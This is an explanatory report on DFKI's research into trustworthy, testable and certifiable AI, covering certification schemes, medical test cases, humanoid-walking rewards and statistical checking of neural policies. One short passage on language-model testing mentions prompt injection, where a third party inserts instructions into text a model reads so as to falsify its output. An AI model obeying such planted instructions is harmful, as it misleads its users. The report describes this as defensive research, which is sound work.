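# DFKI's research on trustworthy, testable and certifiable AI

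## DFKI and what it means by trustworthy AI

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI, after its German name) is a non-profit public-private partnership founded in 1988. The federal government, several German states, universities and technology companies have seats on its supervisory board. Its main sites are in Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken, Bremen, Darmstadt and Lower Saxony, with laboratories in Berlin and Lübeck. According to DFKI's *Company Profile*, about 960 researchers and administrators and 600 graduate students work there on more than 560 projects. DFKI has no institutional base funding and relies on project grants and work for industry. In its entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026), DFKI declared about €71 million in grants from 22 public bodies for 2025. The federal research ministry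 gave the most, about €25.5 million, and the European Commission gave about €8.6 million. Commercial work was DFKI's second-largest source of income, after public grants. Because DFKI is funded project by project, the public first learns of much of its work on trustworthy AI from project descriptions, often before there are results.

DFKI's researchers use "trustworthy AI", or "Trusted AI", to mean AI for which there is evidence that it is reliable, safe, fair, transparent and open to human oversight. They prefer to call such evidence a "guarantee", meaning a checkable statement about how a system will behave under stated conditions. People can produce evidence about a system in several ways, which are easy to confuse.

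### Testing, verification, certification, accreditation

To test a program that labels photographs of moles "melanoma" or "harmless", a laboratory runs it on photographs for which biopsies have already settled the diagnosis and counts the mistakes. If the program finds 190 of 200 melanomas, its detection rate is 95 per cent, but because the sample is small, the true rate for similar patients could plausibly lie anywhere between about 91 and 97 per cent. If nearly all the photographs show pale skin, the figure is of little use to a patient with dark skin.

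Formal verification proves properties of a mathematical model of the program. For example, an engineer might prove that changing the brightness of a particular photograph by up to two per cent cannot change the program's answer. The proof covers every change in that range, which testing cannot do, but it does not show that the original answer was correct.

In certification, an independent body checks a program and its documentation against a defined set of requirements and confirms in writing that the program meets them. A certificate is therefore about as useful as the requirements behind it. In accreditation, an authority officially recognises that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do its work. Accreditation makes a laboratory's test results more believable, but it does not improve the classifiers the laboratory tests.

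In the European Union, the AI Act determines how much of this a developer has to do. It sorts systems into four classes by risk. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that risk combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be. The Act prohibits systems of unacceptable risk, such as social scoring by authorities. High-risk systems must meet strict requirements; the Council of the EU lists data governance, transparency, documentation, human oversight and robustness. The Belgian regulator BIPT counts AI applications in healthcare as high-risk. Providers of limited-risk systems mainly have to be open about them, for instance by telling users that they are dealing with an AI. Spam filters and most other everyday applications face few rules or none.

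The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Under an amendment that EU legislators adopted in summer 2026, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence*). A skin-cancer classifier sold as a medical device would normally be subject to the later date.

### CERTAIN

DFKI's centre for trustworthy AI is CERTAIN, the Centre for European Research in Trusted AI, in Saarbrücken, which is unrelated to other projects of the same name. It opened on 19 September 2023 with a ceremony at Saarland University. *CERTAIN* (2023), DFKI's press release for the opening, gives the goal as technology that provides "functional guarantees", so that AI systems do exactly what their designers intended.

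Start-up money came from the European Regional Development Fund (ERDF) through a project called toCERTAIN, which Saarland's economics ministry also supports. In the project description, DFKI's *ToCertain*, the researchers call the current state of research and application "still very inadequate" on guarantees, although industry is asking for them and for certification. The publication DFKI lists for the project is a four-page paper from July 2026 on a shared vocabulary for research on people and AI working together. It is reasonable groundwork for a scattered field but contains no guarantee about any system.

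CERTAIN describes itself as a consortium that is "legally part of DFKI". Certification requires confirmation by an independent body, so CERTAIN could not provide that confirmation for a system DFKI had built. CERTAIN's earlier website lists Saarland University, the Fraunhofer and Max Planck research organisations, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the French institute IRT SystemX among its partners.

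The centre has four goals: to do excellent research on trustworthiness; to work with industry, standards bodies and politicians on certification requirements, AI literacy and practical applications; to "defragment" the European field, in which many groups work on trustworthy AI with little contact; and to keep up communication among its members and with the public. According to CERTAIN, the research includes doctoral work on safe reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), on the inner workings of language models, and on guardrails for large models. CERTAIN also communicates through events. Its archive of them, *See what happened*, runs from technical talks to a film screening, with further Trusted AI Days in February and October 2026. Another DFKI centre, in Kaiserslautern, does most of the practical quality testing for companies and belongs to the federal initiative MISSION KI.

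CERTAIN lists "define AI trust labels" among its tasks on its mission page, but said in a June 2025 press release that it "does not create labels, but real orientation". These statements are compatible if the centre means to help write the criteria for a label that another body will award. CERTAIN may also be using "label" in the release to mean a badge without substance, since the next sentence is about establishing trust through verifiable criteria. It does not name a label, its criteria or an issuing body in either text, so the trust label is only an intention for now.

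The same release announced a modular training programme on the AI Act for people who develop, operate or evaluate AI systems. CERTAIN was still developing the programme in June 2025. Its modules are to give practical training in risk management, transparency, fairness and technical robustness, and to prepare participants for later specialised training and certification. The Act has since been amended. Companies that provide or use AI must still take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but the Act does not require anyone to reach a specific level, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A course of this kind could help a company show that it has taken such measures, but it would not certify the company's AI.

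### Four routes to a guarantee

CERTAIN's researchers group their methods into four categories: guarantees by design, by tools, by insight and by interaction. They announced a demonstration of each for the 2025 Hannover Messe, an industrial trade fair, and DFKI's *CERTAIN* describes all four. Not all of them lead to a checkable statement about a system's behaviour.

The tools that provide guarantees are tests. The demonstration showed systematic methods for checking whether a generative AI system's outputs are admissible. Such a check can give a reproducible result, for example that 990 out of 1,000 answers to a fixed set of prompts broke none of the listed rules. The result holds for those prompts, and applies to real use only as far as real use resembles them.

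With guarantees by design, developers build verifiable safety and fairness features into a system from the start. The demonstration was limited to content checkers, which screen training data against security and fairness requirements before anyone trains a model on it. For the skin-cancer program, a checker might establish that at least a fifth of the training photographs show dark skin. The finished program could still do badly on dark skin, because the check covers only the data.

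DFKI recommends a more ambitious version of the same route in CERTAIN's *Trusted AI at AI Action Summit in Paris*. This version uses "neuro-explicit" systems, which combine a neural network with explicit knowledge and logical inference. For example, a fixed rule could refer every mole above a certain diameter to a dermatologist, whatever the network's answer. Anyone can read that rule, and an engineer can prove that the program always follows it. The proof would still depend on the program measuring the diameter correctly, and if a neural network does the measuring, part of the original difficulty returns.

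Guarantees by insight come from simulations and visualisations that make decisions easier to follow. A heat map over a photograph might show that the classifier's answer depends heavily on the ruler that doctors tend to place beside suspicious moles. That is useful to know, but it doesn't support a prediction about the next photograph until someone tests the suspicion by cropping out the rulers and measuring the error rate again.

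The example of interaction at the fair was an interface that lets a user change parameters and have the model calculate new predictions. DFKI's *Trustworthy AI* uses the term more broadly, to include human feedback in the learning process, so that systems fit what society expects of them. Feedback may well improve a system, but it also weakens the existing evidence, because the 95 per cent figure applies to the classifier before it was retrained. Insight and interaction help people to understand or correct a system, but "guarantee" is too strong a word for either.

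### Must guarantees come before ethics?

Philipp Slusallek, who heads DFKI's Saarbrücken site and is CERTAIN's founding director, gave the centre something like a founding argument at its launch. "The proper functioning of AI software is crucial," he said. "Only on the basis of guarantees can we meaningfully discuss its ethics." He left it at two sentences, but the reasoning is not hard to fill in:

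1. An ethical judgement about an AI system is a judgement about what the system will do to people.
2. Without a guarantee, nobody knows what the system will do.
3. A judgement about unknown behaviour has no meaningful content.
4. So guarantees have to come before ethics.

This is partly right. A hospital that calls its skin-cancer program fair says very little if nobody has measured how often the program misses melanomas in different groups of patients. Many published AI principles have the same defect.

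The first premise is too narrow, however. Whether patients agreed to the use of their photographs and who should be held responsible for a missed tumour are ethical questions that don't depend on an error rate. Social scoring is an even clearer example, because European legislators banned it regardless of whether the systems work as designed.

The second premise involves a choice, because someone has to define proper functioning before anyone can guarantee that the classifier functions properly. Lowering the threshold for raising the alarm catches more melanomas but also sends more healthy people for biopsies. Choosing the threshold is partly a moral question, and the engineer needs the answer before the test begins. Kevin Baum, who has headed CERTAIN, similarly writes on the centre's earlier website that people want AI models to have many properties at once, that it is not well understood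 how far these are compatible, and that someone has to justify the trade-offs.

Against the third premise, people discuss the ethics of uncertain things all the time. If nobody knows how a program will behave on dark skin, for example, that is a moral reason to keep it out of a clinic. It is more defensible to say, much as Vera Sikes of the BSI does on the same website, that responsible *use* of AI requires independent and verifiable confirmation of its security and trustworthiness. Ethical discussion can start long before a system meets that condition.

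CERTAIN's own position has moved away from Slusallek's ordering, or perhaps never quite matched it. In describing its research perspectives, the centre calls legal, ethical, empirical and societal insights "indispensable" and counts human oversight among its subjects. Baum goes further and points out that we also trust institutions, organisations and processes, which lie beyond formal proof. It is fair to add that we trust them on other evidence, such as a court's record and the chance to appeal against its decisions. In DFKI's *2nd Trusted AI Day sends a strong signal for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Slusallek himself speaks of combining technological excellence with legal, ethical and social requirements, without saying which comes first.

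### Trust by Design

*AI Engineering for Trust by Design*, a paper André Meyer-Vitali wrote for the 2024 MODELSWARD software engineering conference, gives the fullest account of how to build such systems. Meyer-Vitali, a principal investigator at CERTAIN, starts from a weakness in how developers evaluate machine learning. They measure performance on test data that the system did not train on, but a good score does not show that the system can tell a normal situation from an abnormal one. A classifier for skin moles will return an answer even for a photograph of a coffee stain. To notice that something is wrong, a system needs explicit assumptions about the world, and a network that learns only from data has none that anyone can inspect. Meyer-Vitali therefore wants hybrid systems, which combine learning with explicit knowledge, and he bases their engineering on four pillars.

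*Models and explanations* are explicit descriptions of concepts, relationships and rules that hold throughout some context, such as anatomy or the law of gravity. They let engineers exclude impossible results and predict behaviour outside the training data.

*Causality* concerns what produces what, and *grounding* concerns how a system's symbols connect to real things. Meyer-Vitali's toy example of causality has two causes, X and Y, and an effect Z = 2X + 3Y. If X and Y are both 1, then Z is 5. Raising X to 2 while keeping Y at 1 makes Z 7, which shows what would have happened had X been different. Setting Z to 7 directly changes neither X nor Y, because causation, unlike correlation, has a direction. The same reasoning can be used to test fairness, by changing a patient's sex in the causal model and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

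*Modularity and compositionality* mean building a system from small parts, each with stated conditions on its inputs and outputs, because small parts are easier to verify than one large block. The skin-cancer program might have one part that finds the mole and another that classifies it. The proofs for the two parts can be combined into a proof for the whole program only if the first part's output always meets the second part's input conditions.

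*Human agency and oversight* leave the overview, the final decision and the responsibility with a person, even when software agents carry out the tasks.

Later in 2024, in *Human-AI Engineering for Adults*, he and Wico Mulder of the Dutch research organisation TNO added a fifth pillar, *maturity models*. They place an AI member of a team on three scales: autonomy, from human control to full autonomy; communication, from simple coordination of tasks to taking account of what teammates think and want; and the reach of the system's effects, from one person to the whole of society. Unlike the other pillars, this one describes how far a system has come and does not explain how to build one. Their worked example is a causal diagram of city life that links weather, heating and transport to energy use and emissions. It is an illustration and includes no measurements. Both papers leave practical methods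 and tools to future work.

The papers also make the broad claim that language models involve no grammar or semantics and do not understand language at all. The engineering case does not depend on this claim, because it is enough that nobody can reliably predict when such a model will fail, which the papers also say.

Both papers describe a dilemma. We want AI systems to make intelligent decisions for us, which means delegating to them and accepting that they will do things we did not foresee, but we also want them to be predictable, verifiable, safe and accountable. Meyer-Vitali and Mulder do not think engineers can have all of this everywhere. They see a trade-off between entirely predictable, correct behaviour and plausible, adaptive behaviour. They expect the goal to shift from guaranteeing correctness to verifying plausibility, because AI outputs are often probabilistic, with more than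 one acceptable answer.

This is much less than CERTAIN promised at its launch, when it said systems would perform exactly as designed, but it could still yield weaker guarantees. If "plausible" means "consistent with an explicit model", an engineer can check that the skin-cancer program never reports a tumour wider than the patch of skin in the photograph. Engineers would still have to test whether the program correctly identifies a mole as a melanoma.

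## Testing: quality criteria for high-risk AI and five medical applications

Much of DFKI's work on testing was part of MISSION KI, a German federal initiative that ran from May 2023 to December 2025. The national academy of science and engineering, acatech, led it with €32 million from the federal government. In *MISSION KI* (2023), the press release that introduced the testing partners, acatech listed three aims: to link data spaces across sectors and countries, to help AI start-ups grow and find investors, and to develop testing standards as the basis for a voluntary German quality label.

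The partners presented a voluntary quality standard and a digital testing portal in Berlin on 26 November 2025. The standard is for AI below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, whereas DFKI's part of the initiative mainly concerned high-risk systems in medicine.

### The standard for low-risk AI

The standard goes back to an expert group of the European Commission, which published ethics guidelines in 2019. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) lists the group's seven requirements. A system should be under human control, technically robust, careful with personal data, transparent, fair to different groups of people, and good for society and the environment, and someone should be accountable for it. The MISSION KI partners work with six quality dimensions instead:

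- reliability, including robustness and fallback plans
- cybersecurity against attacks specific to AI
- data quality, protection and governance
- non-discrimination, including accessibility
- transparency, including documentation and explainability
- human oversight and control

Accountability and societal and environmental well-being no longer have a dimension of their own.

A company assesses its system in six steps, which OECD's *MISSION KI*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, describes in some detail:

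1. The company describes the system's purpose, components, interfaces and setting.
2. It analyses protection needs, which means deciding how much each dimension matters for this use and rating the need as high, moderate or low. For software that distributes electricity, non-discrimination matters little and transparency a great deal, because operators and regulators must be able to check the decisions. Some dimensions can drop out altogether, but reliability always stays in.
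3. It works through a catalogue that breaks each dimension, or value, into criteria, each criterion into indicators, and each indicator into "observables", which are things an assessor can look up or measure. Each observable gets a grade from A (best) to D (requirement not met).
4. It documents the evidence for the grades, including technical tests.
5. It compares the grades with the protection needs. A high need calls for an A.
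6. It writes a report and watches for changes. The result holds only for the version assessed, and lapses if the purpose changes, the system changes significantly or conditions drift too far.

Suppose a company sells a program that sorts customer complaints by urgency. One criterion for non-discrimination is to avoid unjustified bias. An indicator might be whether equally urgent complaints get equal treatment, and an observable might be the result of running the same 300 complaints through the program once in fluent German and once in broken German. This invented example shows the purpose of the catalogue, which is to connect non-discrimination, which no one can measure, to something measurable, such as the difference between two rankings.

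The OECD entry has two versions of the pass rule. In one, the grades must reach the target for every criterion, and in the other, for every value. If the second version lets a company average across a whole value, good accessibility could make up for biased decisions. Under either version, a pass means that the company's measures look appropriate to the needs it identified, but it does not quantify the remaining risk.

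Much of this method predates MISSION KI and draws on three sources. The scheme of values, criteria, indicators and observables comes from *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, a specification by the German electrical engineering association VDE. VDE wrote it for products that need a particularly demanding level of trust, and included tables on working conditions in the supply chain and on ecological sustainability. The other two sources are the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue by the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, and the BSI's catalogue for AI cloud services. Under the Fraunhofer catalogue, as under the standard, assessors first derive criteria from the risks of a particular use and then argue from concrete measures that the system meets them. The catalogue deliberately leaves out general software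 issues such as code quality, so a badly written program could still get a good result.

### How much is a self-assessment worth?

The European expert group turned its seven requirements into a self-assessment list in 2020. Critics objected that the list had no assessment criterion and left companies to judge themselves, as *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports. The MISSION KI partners have dealt with the first objection. The second still applies because external review is optional and a company can rate its own protection needs, choose its own evidence and assign its own grades. It can also lower the grade it has to reach by rating a need moderate instead of high.

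In VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), project manager Nora Dörr defends the approach by pointing to start-ups and small firms, which have little money and few staff for bringing an AI system to market. The standard gives them practical guidance on where to improve and a way to demonstrate quality. VDE adds that it gives public buyers uniform criteria for comparing products.

This is a reasonable answer for low-risk AI. These companies have few legal obligations beyond transparency, so without self-assessment there would often be no assessment at all. A company that writes down its grades and evidence at least gives customers something to check. The point about comparing products is weaker. If two bidders have graded themselves, the better grade may only reflect more generous grading, and a buyer would learn more from the evidence than from the grades. These arguments would not justify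 self-assessment for a program that looks for cancer.

Companies can also pay VDE for help. In *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the association offers to prepare the protection needs analysis with the customer, accompany the assessment and document the results jointly. An experienced adviser will catch mistakes, but cannot independently examine an assessment they helped to write. Germany's TÜV testing organisations plan to offer independent AI certification from 2027. In *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, their association, TÜV-Verband, reports that 73 per cent of respondents to its own survey called voluntary certificates and seals from independent bodies important. The TÜV organisations sell such certificates, but the finding is easy to believe.

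The label that acatech announced in 2023 does not appear in VDE's account of the launch. Companies receive a test report, which VDE calls "structured proof of quality".

### What DFKI did and did not contribute

VDE names itself, the consultancy PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and Fraunhofer IAIS as the developers of the standard. DFKI is not among them. In 2023, acatech listed the same five organisations and CertifAI as testing partners. It gave DFKI a different role, as its partner for a new AI centre in Kaiserslautern, where the initiative would try out testing methods on real applications.

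DFKI's descriptions are a little unclear about this. In one text, DFKI refers to "DFKI's MISSION KI project", which is accurate only for DFKI's share of the initiative. In another, it writes that the initiative is producing testing standards for low-risk and high-risk systems, and that DFKI is working especially on the high-risk part. The standard the partners presented in 2025 covers only low-risk systems.

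### TrustifAI

DFKI's share is called TrustifAI. It is unrelated to the similarly named TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of the Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA. The Austrian firm sells independent testing and certification, as advertised in TÜV AUSTRIA's *Vertrauenswürdige KI*, and is one of the institutions behind the white paper by Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*.

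Ludger van Elst and Adriano Lucieri explain the German project in *Vertrauenswürdige KI und Sprachtechnologie*, a DFKI magazine issue from September 2024. They start by asking how providers can ensure quality while developing a system, and how users can tell which systems on the market deserve the trust they need to place in them. DFKI has planned a software platform to address each question. A *quality platform* is meant to recommend particular techniques to developers as they build a system, and a *test platform* is meant to measure aspects of trustworthiness with technical tools. To support both, DFKI is to develop quality criteria and test methods, especially for high-risk applications.

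DFKI chose health care as the first field partly because Rhineland-Palatinate, where Kaiserslautern lies, has many medical, pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies. DFKI's *TrustifAI*, the project page, names five applications on which to try out the methods:

- detecting skin cancer in dermatoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of the skin
- identifying possible problems with intubation before an operation, from medical video
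- supporting decisions about tumour treatment
- forecasting demand for ambulances and planning the service
- training therapists in psychotherapeutic outpatient clinics

In the 2024 article, the fifth application is better treatment plans for psychiatric patients. DFKI may have changed the application or described the same one in two ways. A test based on the 2024 description would measure whether patients recover, while a test based on the other description would measure what therapists learn.

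Some of the applications are also easier to test than others. A biopsy shows whether a mole was a melanoma, and later call records show whether a forecast of ambulance demand was accurate. A program for tumour treatment is much harder to test, because doctors see only how a patient did on the chosen treatment, not how the same patient would have done on another. A tester could measure how often the program agrees with a panel of specialists, but agreement with experts is not quite the same as benefit to the patient.

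### From non-discrimination to a number

DFKI has not published its criteria for the skin-cancer application. The following example uses illustrative numbers to show how a tester could get from an abstract requirement to a verdict.

For this program, the demand for non-discrimination might become the criterion that it must not serve patients with dark skin worse than patients with light skin. "Serve" is still vague, so the tester needs a metric. An obvious choice is the detection rate, calculated separately for each group. But a program that flagged every mole on dark skin would have a perfect detection rate there, so the tester also calculates the false alarm rate, the share of harmless moles that the program flags.

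Next comes a threshold. Suppose that doctors and patients' representatives agree on a detection rate of at least 85 per cent in each group, and on false alarms for at most 20 per cent of harmless moles. Because any sample is subject to chance, they also insist that the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate lie above 85 per cent. (Such an interval is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well.)

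The test set consists of photographs with biopsy results, from patients whose pictures the developers did not use in training. It contains 200 melanomas on light skin and 40 on dark skin. Suppose false alarms stay under the limit in both groups, and the program finds these melanomas:

| Group | Melanomas found | Detection rate | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 190 of 200 | 95% | 91–97% | pass |
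| Dark skin | 36 of 40 | 90% | 77–96% | fail |
| Dark skin, larger test set | 180 of 200 | 90% | 85–93% | narrow pass |

The program fails on dark skin with 40 melanomas and passes with 200, although its detection rate is 90 per cent both times. It fails the first time because 40 cases are too few to tell how well it works on dark skin, not because it has been shown to work badly. Melanoma is much rarer in people with dark skin, so collecting the other 160 photographs might well be the most expensive part of the test.

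The wording of the rule matters just as much. If the tester had required only that the two measured rates differ by no more than five percentage points, the program would have passed with the small test set, since 95 minus 90 is exactly five. Both rules sound sensible, but the program passes one and fails the other on the same data. A developer who can choose the rule after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the program passes, which is a good reason to have someone else write the criteria beforehand. DFKI has taken on this work for high-risk systems, and making it public would be valuable.

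In August 2026, the DFKI project page gave no duration for TrustifAI and listed no results, tools or publications. DFKI's text for the 2025 Hannover Messe, *The Innovation and Quality Centre (IQZ) Kaiserslautern*, described the tests on the five medical applications as still to come. No results from these tests appear to be public, and neither do the two platforms. MISSION KI ended in December 2025, and it is unclear whether TrustifAI continued after that.

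DFKI has built the Secure Machine Learning Architecture (SEMLA) so that researchers can work on such sensitive data. Patient data stays on DFKI's own computers in Kaiserslautern, and people label it and run experiments in a laboratory in Saarbrücken, where a hand-vein scanner controls entry. DFKI reported in 2024 that it was already using SEMLA to train neural networks on data from medical projects, but did not say whether TrustifAI was one of them.

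### Advice for companies in Kaiserslautern and Osnabrück

DFKI and MISSION KI jointly ran the Innovation and Quality Centre (IQZ) in Kaiserslautern, mainly for start-ups and for small and medium-sized firms from any industry. The original plan, described in DFKI's *MISSION KI*, included a public showroom and a test environment for AI. According to DFKI's *Innovation & Quality Center Kaiserslautern*, the centre mostly offers advice. Staff introduce a company to open-source testing tools, help it choose among them, show it how to build quality checks into development, help it work out its risk class under the AI Act, and take on custom consulting. The centre has also offered quality checks of individual applications and regular workshops, such as one in November 2024 on leadership and trustworthy AI. A small firm that has never tested a model could benefit a lot from this help because it would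 leave with better tests of its own, though it would not receive a certificate.

A second project, CRAI (Center of Research and Development of Trustworthy AI Applications for Mid-sized Companies), does similar work in Osnabrück over a longer period. The federal digital ministry and the state of Lower Saxony fund it. It began in October 2024 and was due to open to companies in spring 2025, according to aconium's *Lower Saxony real world laboratory for AI applications launched*. DFKI lists a hospital, a logistics group, a maker of glass façades and Lower Saxony's data protection commissioner among its partners.

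CRAI has two guiding ideas. With "compliance by design", companies deal with legal requirements while they develop a system instead of afterwards. With "regulatory learning", the project passes its experience on to the authorities, who can also have open legal questions tested in practice. When CRAI started, the commissioner, Denis Lehmkemper, said in a statement published by LfD Niedersachsen that he hoped for ideas on how to apply the rules for such laboratories and perhaps develop them further. DFKI calls CRAI a "regulatory sandbox" in some places and a "living lab" in others. "Living lab" fits better, because a sandbox under the AI Act is a testing scheme that a public authority sets up, and CRAI is a research project in which an authority takes part.

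DFKI has promised a CRAI platform with training materials, evaluation tools and "certified AI models", without saying who would certify the models or against what standard. Sophie Haas and colleagues have already produced something more modest, a decision tree that helps developers choose a method for explaining an AI system's outputs in a given context. This choice is difficult because there are many such methods and they suit different questions. The tree helps developers choose a suitable explanation, but it does not test whether the system works.

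### Testing language models

A language model can be used for many different tasks, unlike a skin-cancer classifier, which has only one, so it is hard to say what a test of the model should measure. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) recommends assessing the application instead. A systematic assessment requires first defining the application's task and purpose, and two applications with the same target function can carry different risks. A model that drafts discharge letters for a doctor to correct needs different tests from the same model answering patients directly.

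DFKI described its own approach in the September 2024 magazine. Its language technology laboratory in Berlin is developing evaluation criteria for robustness and reliability, and studying how to measure a model's performance within a specialist field, within an application and across languages. For instance, a tester might put the same 500 medical questions to a model in German and in Polish and compare the error rates. Other DFKI researchers study prompt injection, in which a third party tries to falsify a model's output by inserting instructions into the text it reads. They use carefully chosen examples to find the limits of a model's defences.

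They also look inside the models. Simon Ostermann, a computational linguist at DFKI, describes work at CERTAIN on whether language models learn complex rules or only reproduce facts. This matters for testing because a model that has memorised worked examples of calculating a dose from body weight can score as well on familiar cases as one that has learned the rule, but may fail on a new weight that the other should handle. Ostermann's group uses mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of a neural network to find out which parts produce which behaviour. He points to studies that traced sexist answers to particular components of a model, which researchers could then switch off. A tester would then have to repeat the earlier tests, since those components may also affect other behaviour.

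All this was a research programme in 2024, and the magazine contains no test results. One serious obstacle, according to the magazine, is that many providers keep their training data, training methods and settings secret. In response, DFKI supports open models. Through Occiglot, a research collective it helped to start, DFKI has worked on a collection of about 230 million cleaned documents in ten languages, which anyone may inspect. But Occiglot builds on existing models from Meta and Mistral, whose training data, as DFKI acknowledges, are undocumented and therefore hard to trace. Even a tester who has checked the data Occiglot added can hardly rule out that the test questions were in the original model's training data.

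## Verification: what can be proved or measured about learned behaviour

A walking robot chooses new motor commands many times a second, and each command changes the situation in which it makes the next choice, so testers cannot list every situation in advance. DFKI's researchers have therefore looked for ways to prove properties of a whole course of behaviour, or to assess them statistically where they cannot prove them.

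Researchers usually study a policy, the rule a learned controller uses to pick an action in each state. The policy is often a neural network with thousands of numerical weights, and a person can't tell what the robot will do next by reading them.

### A reward for walking properly

The federal research ministry funded VeryHuman, a DFKI project in Bremen on humanoid robots, from June 2020 to May 2024. The project page, *VeryHuman*, lists three research questions: how to state and prove properties of a complex humanoid, how to combine reinforcement learning with optimal control (computing the best movement from a physical model), and how to derive a reward from a symbolic description of a movement. The project's published work answers the third question most clearly.

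In reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function that scores behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the policy until the score is high. Walking is hard to score, and a badly chosen reward can leave the algorithm stuck or produce high-scoring movements that are not walking. *Deriving Rewards for Reinforcement Learning from Symbolic Behaviour Descriptions of Bipedal Walking* (Harnack, Lüth and colleagues, 2023) starts from plain-language descriptions, such as "swing leg is moving forward", and turns them into a hybrid automaton, a model that combines continuous motion with jumps between discrete states.

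Their robot, which exists only in simulation, is a compass walker with two stiff legs joined at the hip and no knees. The angle and turning speed of each leg describe its state. Each of these four numbers can be positive or negative, which divides the possible states into 2⁴ = 16 regions. Steady walking needs to pass through only four of them, in a fixed order. In all four, the stance leg, which carries the weight, turns so that the hip moves forward.

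| Region | Stance foot | Swing foot | Swing leg moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ahead of the hip | behind the hip | forward |
| 2 | ahead of the hip | ahead of the hip | forward |
| 3 | behind the hip | ahead of the hip | forward |
| 4 | behind the hip | ahead of the hip | back, towards the ground |

Within a region, the legs follow the ordinary equations of mechanics. When the swing foot lands at the end of region 4, the legs exchange roles, the model recalculates their speeds after the impact, and the walker is back in region 1.

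The reward follows this cycle. Just after a step, the walker is in region 1 and earns +1 at every moment it stays there. It earns another +1 when the swing foot passes under the hip and region 2 begins, and so on round the cycle. If the hip stalls in region 2 and sinks back, the stance leg turns the wrong way. The walker has now left the cycle and gets −1 until it finds its way back in, which earns +1 again. (Read literally, the printed formula punishes the walker for staying in a region, but the explanation beside it makes clear that staying counts as correct.)

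This reward is a hint and cannot define walking on its own, because a walker standing motionless on one upright leg, with the other raised in front of it, would be in region 4 and could collect +1 indefinitely. Harnack and colleagues therefore combine the hint with a reward for distance covered, a small penalty for jerky control and a large penalty for falling. When they use the hint without a separate reward for forward motion, the penalty for a fall is a thousand times the penalty for a moment outside the cycle.

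### What the walking experiments found

Harnack and colleagues compared four rewards. The first, called sparse, had only the terms for distance, jerkiness and falling. The others added the common reward for moving the hip forward, the new reward for following the cycle, or both at half weight. They trained 15 policies with each reward, for 500,000 simulation steps per policy. As a benchmark, they used a conventional controller that makes the walker move on flat ground as if it were walking down a gentle slope.

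With either extra reward, the policies came close to the best scores after about 200,000 steps, sooner than with the sparse reward. In every set-up except the sparse one, the best policy walked further in ten seconds than the conventional controller. Combining both extra rewards gave the greatest distance and the fastest progress. The cycle reward alone gave about the same distance as the common forward reward but was more consistent, with a standard deviation in walking distance of 0.74 against 1.19.

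These results show that a formal description of a movement can help an algorithm find that movement sooner. The finished walker may still be unsafe, because a penalty for leaving the cycle discourages leaving it but does not prevent it. A safety proof would have to show that, from every starting state in a stated range, the trained network keeps the hip from ever hitting the ground. Harnack and colleagues leave such proofs to future work, but they point out that good software already exists for proving properties of hybrid automata, which is a sensible reason to have chosen one.

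### "In any situation"

DFKI goes much further in its overview of trustworthy AI, where it presents VeryHuman as providing mathematical proof that a robot will behave safely and stably "in any situation". It suggests the approach could one day lead to something like a TÜV seal for humanoids.

The walking paper does not support this. Its walker has no knees, and its swing foot may pass through the floor in mid-step. All the experiments begin from the same position at the same speed, so they cover only one situation, and the paper offers no proof for it.

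The project also got a real humanoid robot, RH5, to walk. RH5 is two metres tall and weighs 62.5 kilograms. According to DFKI's closing announcement, *Synergizing sub-symbolic and symbolic AI*, it reached 0.43 metres per second, which puts it among the fastest humanoids of similar size and drive without active toe joints. It did so using two established engineering methods. One keeps the zero-moment point, where the force from the ground has no tipping effect, under the robot's feet. The other, whole-body control, coordinates all the joints together. The project page lists the RH5 result as a separate paper, and the announcement does not credit the learned reward with it, so the result does not show that RH5 learned to walk from the verified model.

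None of the 19 publications on the project page appears from its title to contain a safety proof for a humanoid. The closest is probably a 2022 paper on estimating the starting states from which a classical controller can stabilise a pendulum. That is a verification question, but a pendulum is much simpler than a humanoid. DFKI's sentence would be accurate as a description of what VeryHuman's researchers hoped to make possible.

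### Counting crashes on a racetrack

Even if nobody can prove that a policy is safe, it may still be possible to measure how often it fails. Statistical model checking uses many simulated runs to estimate how likely a system is to have a property, with a stated error and confidence. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) applies this to neural policies. All five researchers were at Saarland University, so the basic method should not be counted as DFKI's. Timo Gros has since developed it further at DFKI with Verena Wolf and others.

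The method needs a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what happens after each action. The model leaves open which action to take, so the researchers use the network to select it. This leaves a process governed by chance alone, which a computer can simulate any number of times without anyone having to look inside the network.

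The test case is Racetrack, a game in which a car must reach a goal line without hitting a wall. At each turn the policy can change the car's speed by at most one unit in each direction. One time in five the change fails, as if the road were slippery. There is no other traffic, the weather never changes, and the policy always has the car's exact position.

For every square of the map, the researchers estimated the probability that a car starting there would crash. This probability was mostly below 10 per cent on the smallest map but exceeded 50 per cent over considerable areas of the two larger maps, even though these were the best networks that training had produced. The average score during training, the usual measure of progress, can hide such weaknesses. On one map the score rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training runs, while the chance of reaching the goal from an area near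 the start dropped below 25 per cent.

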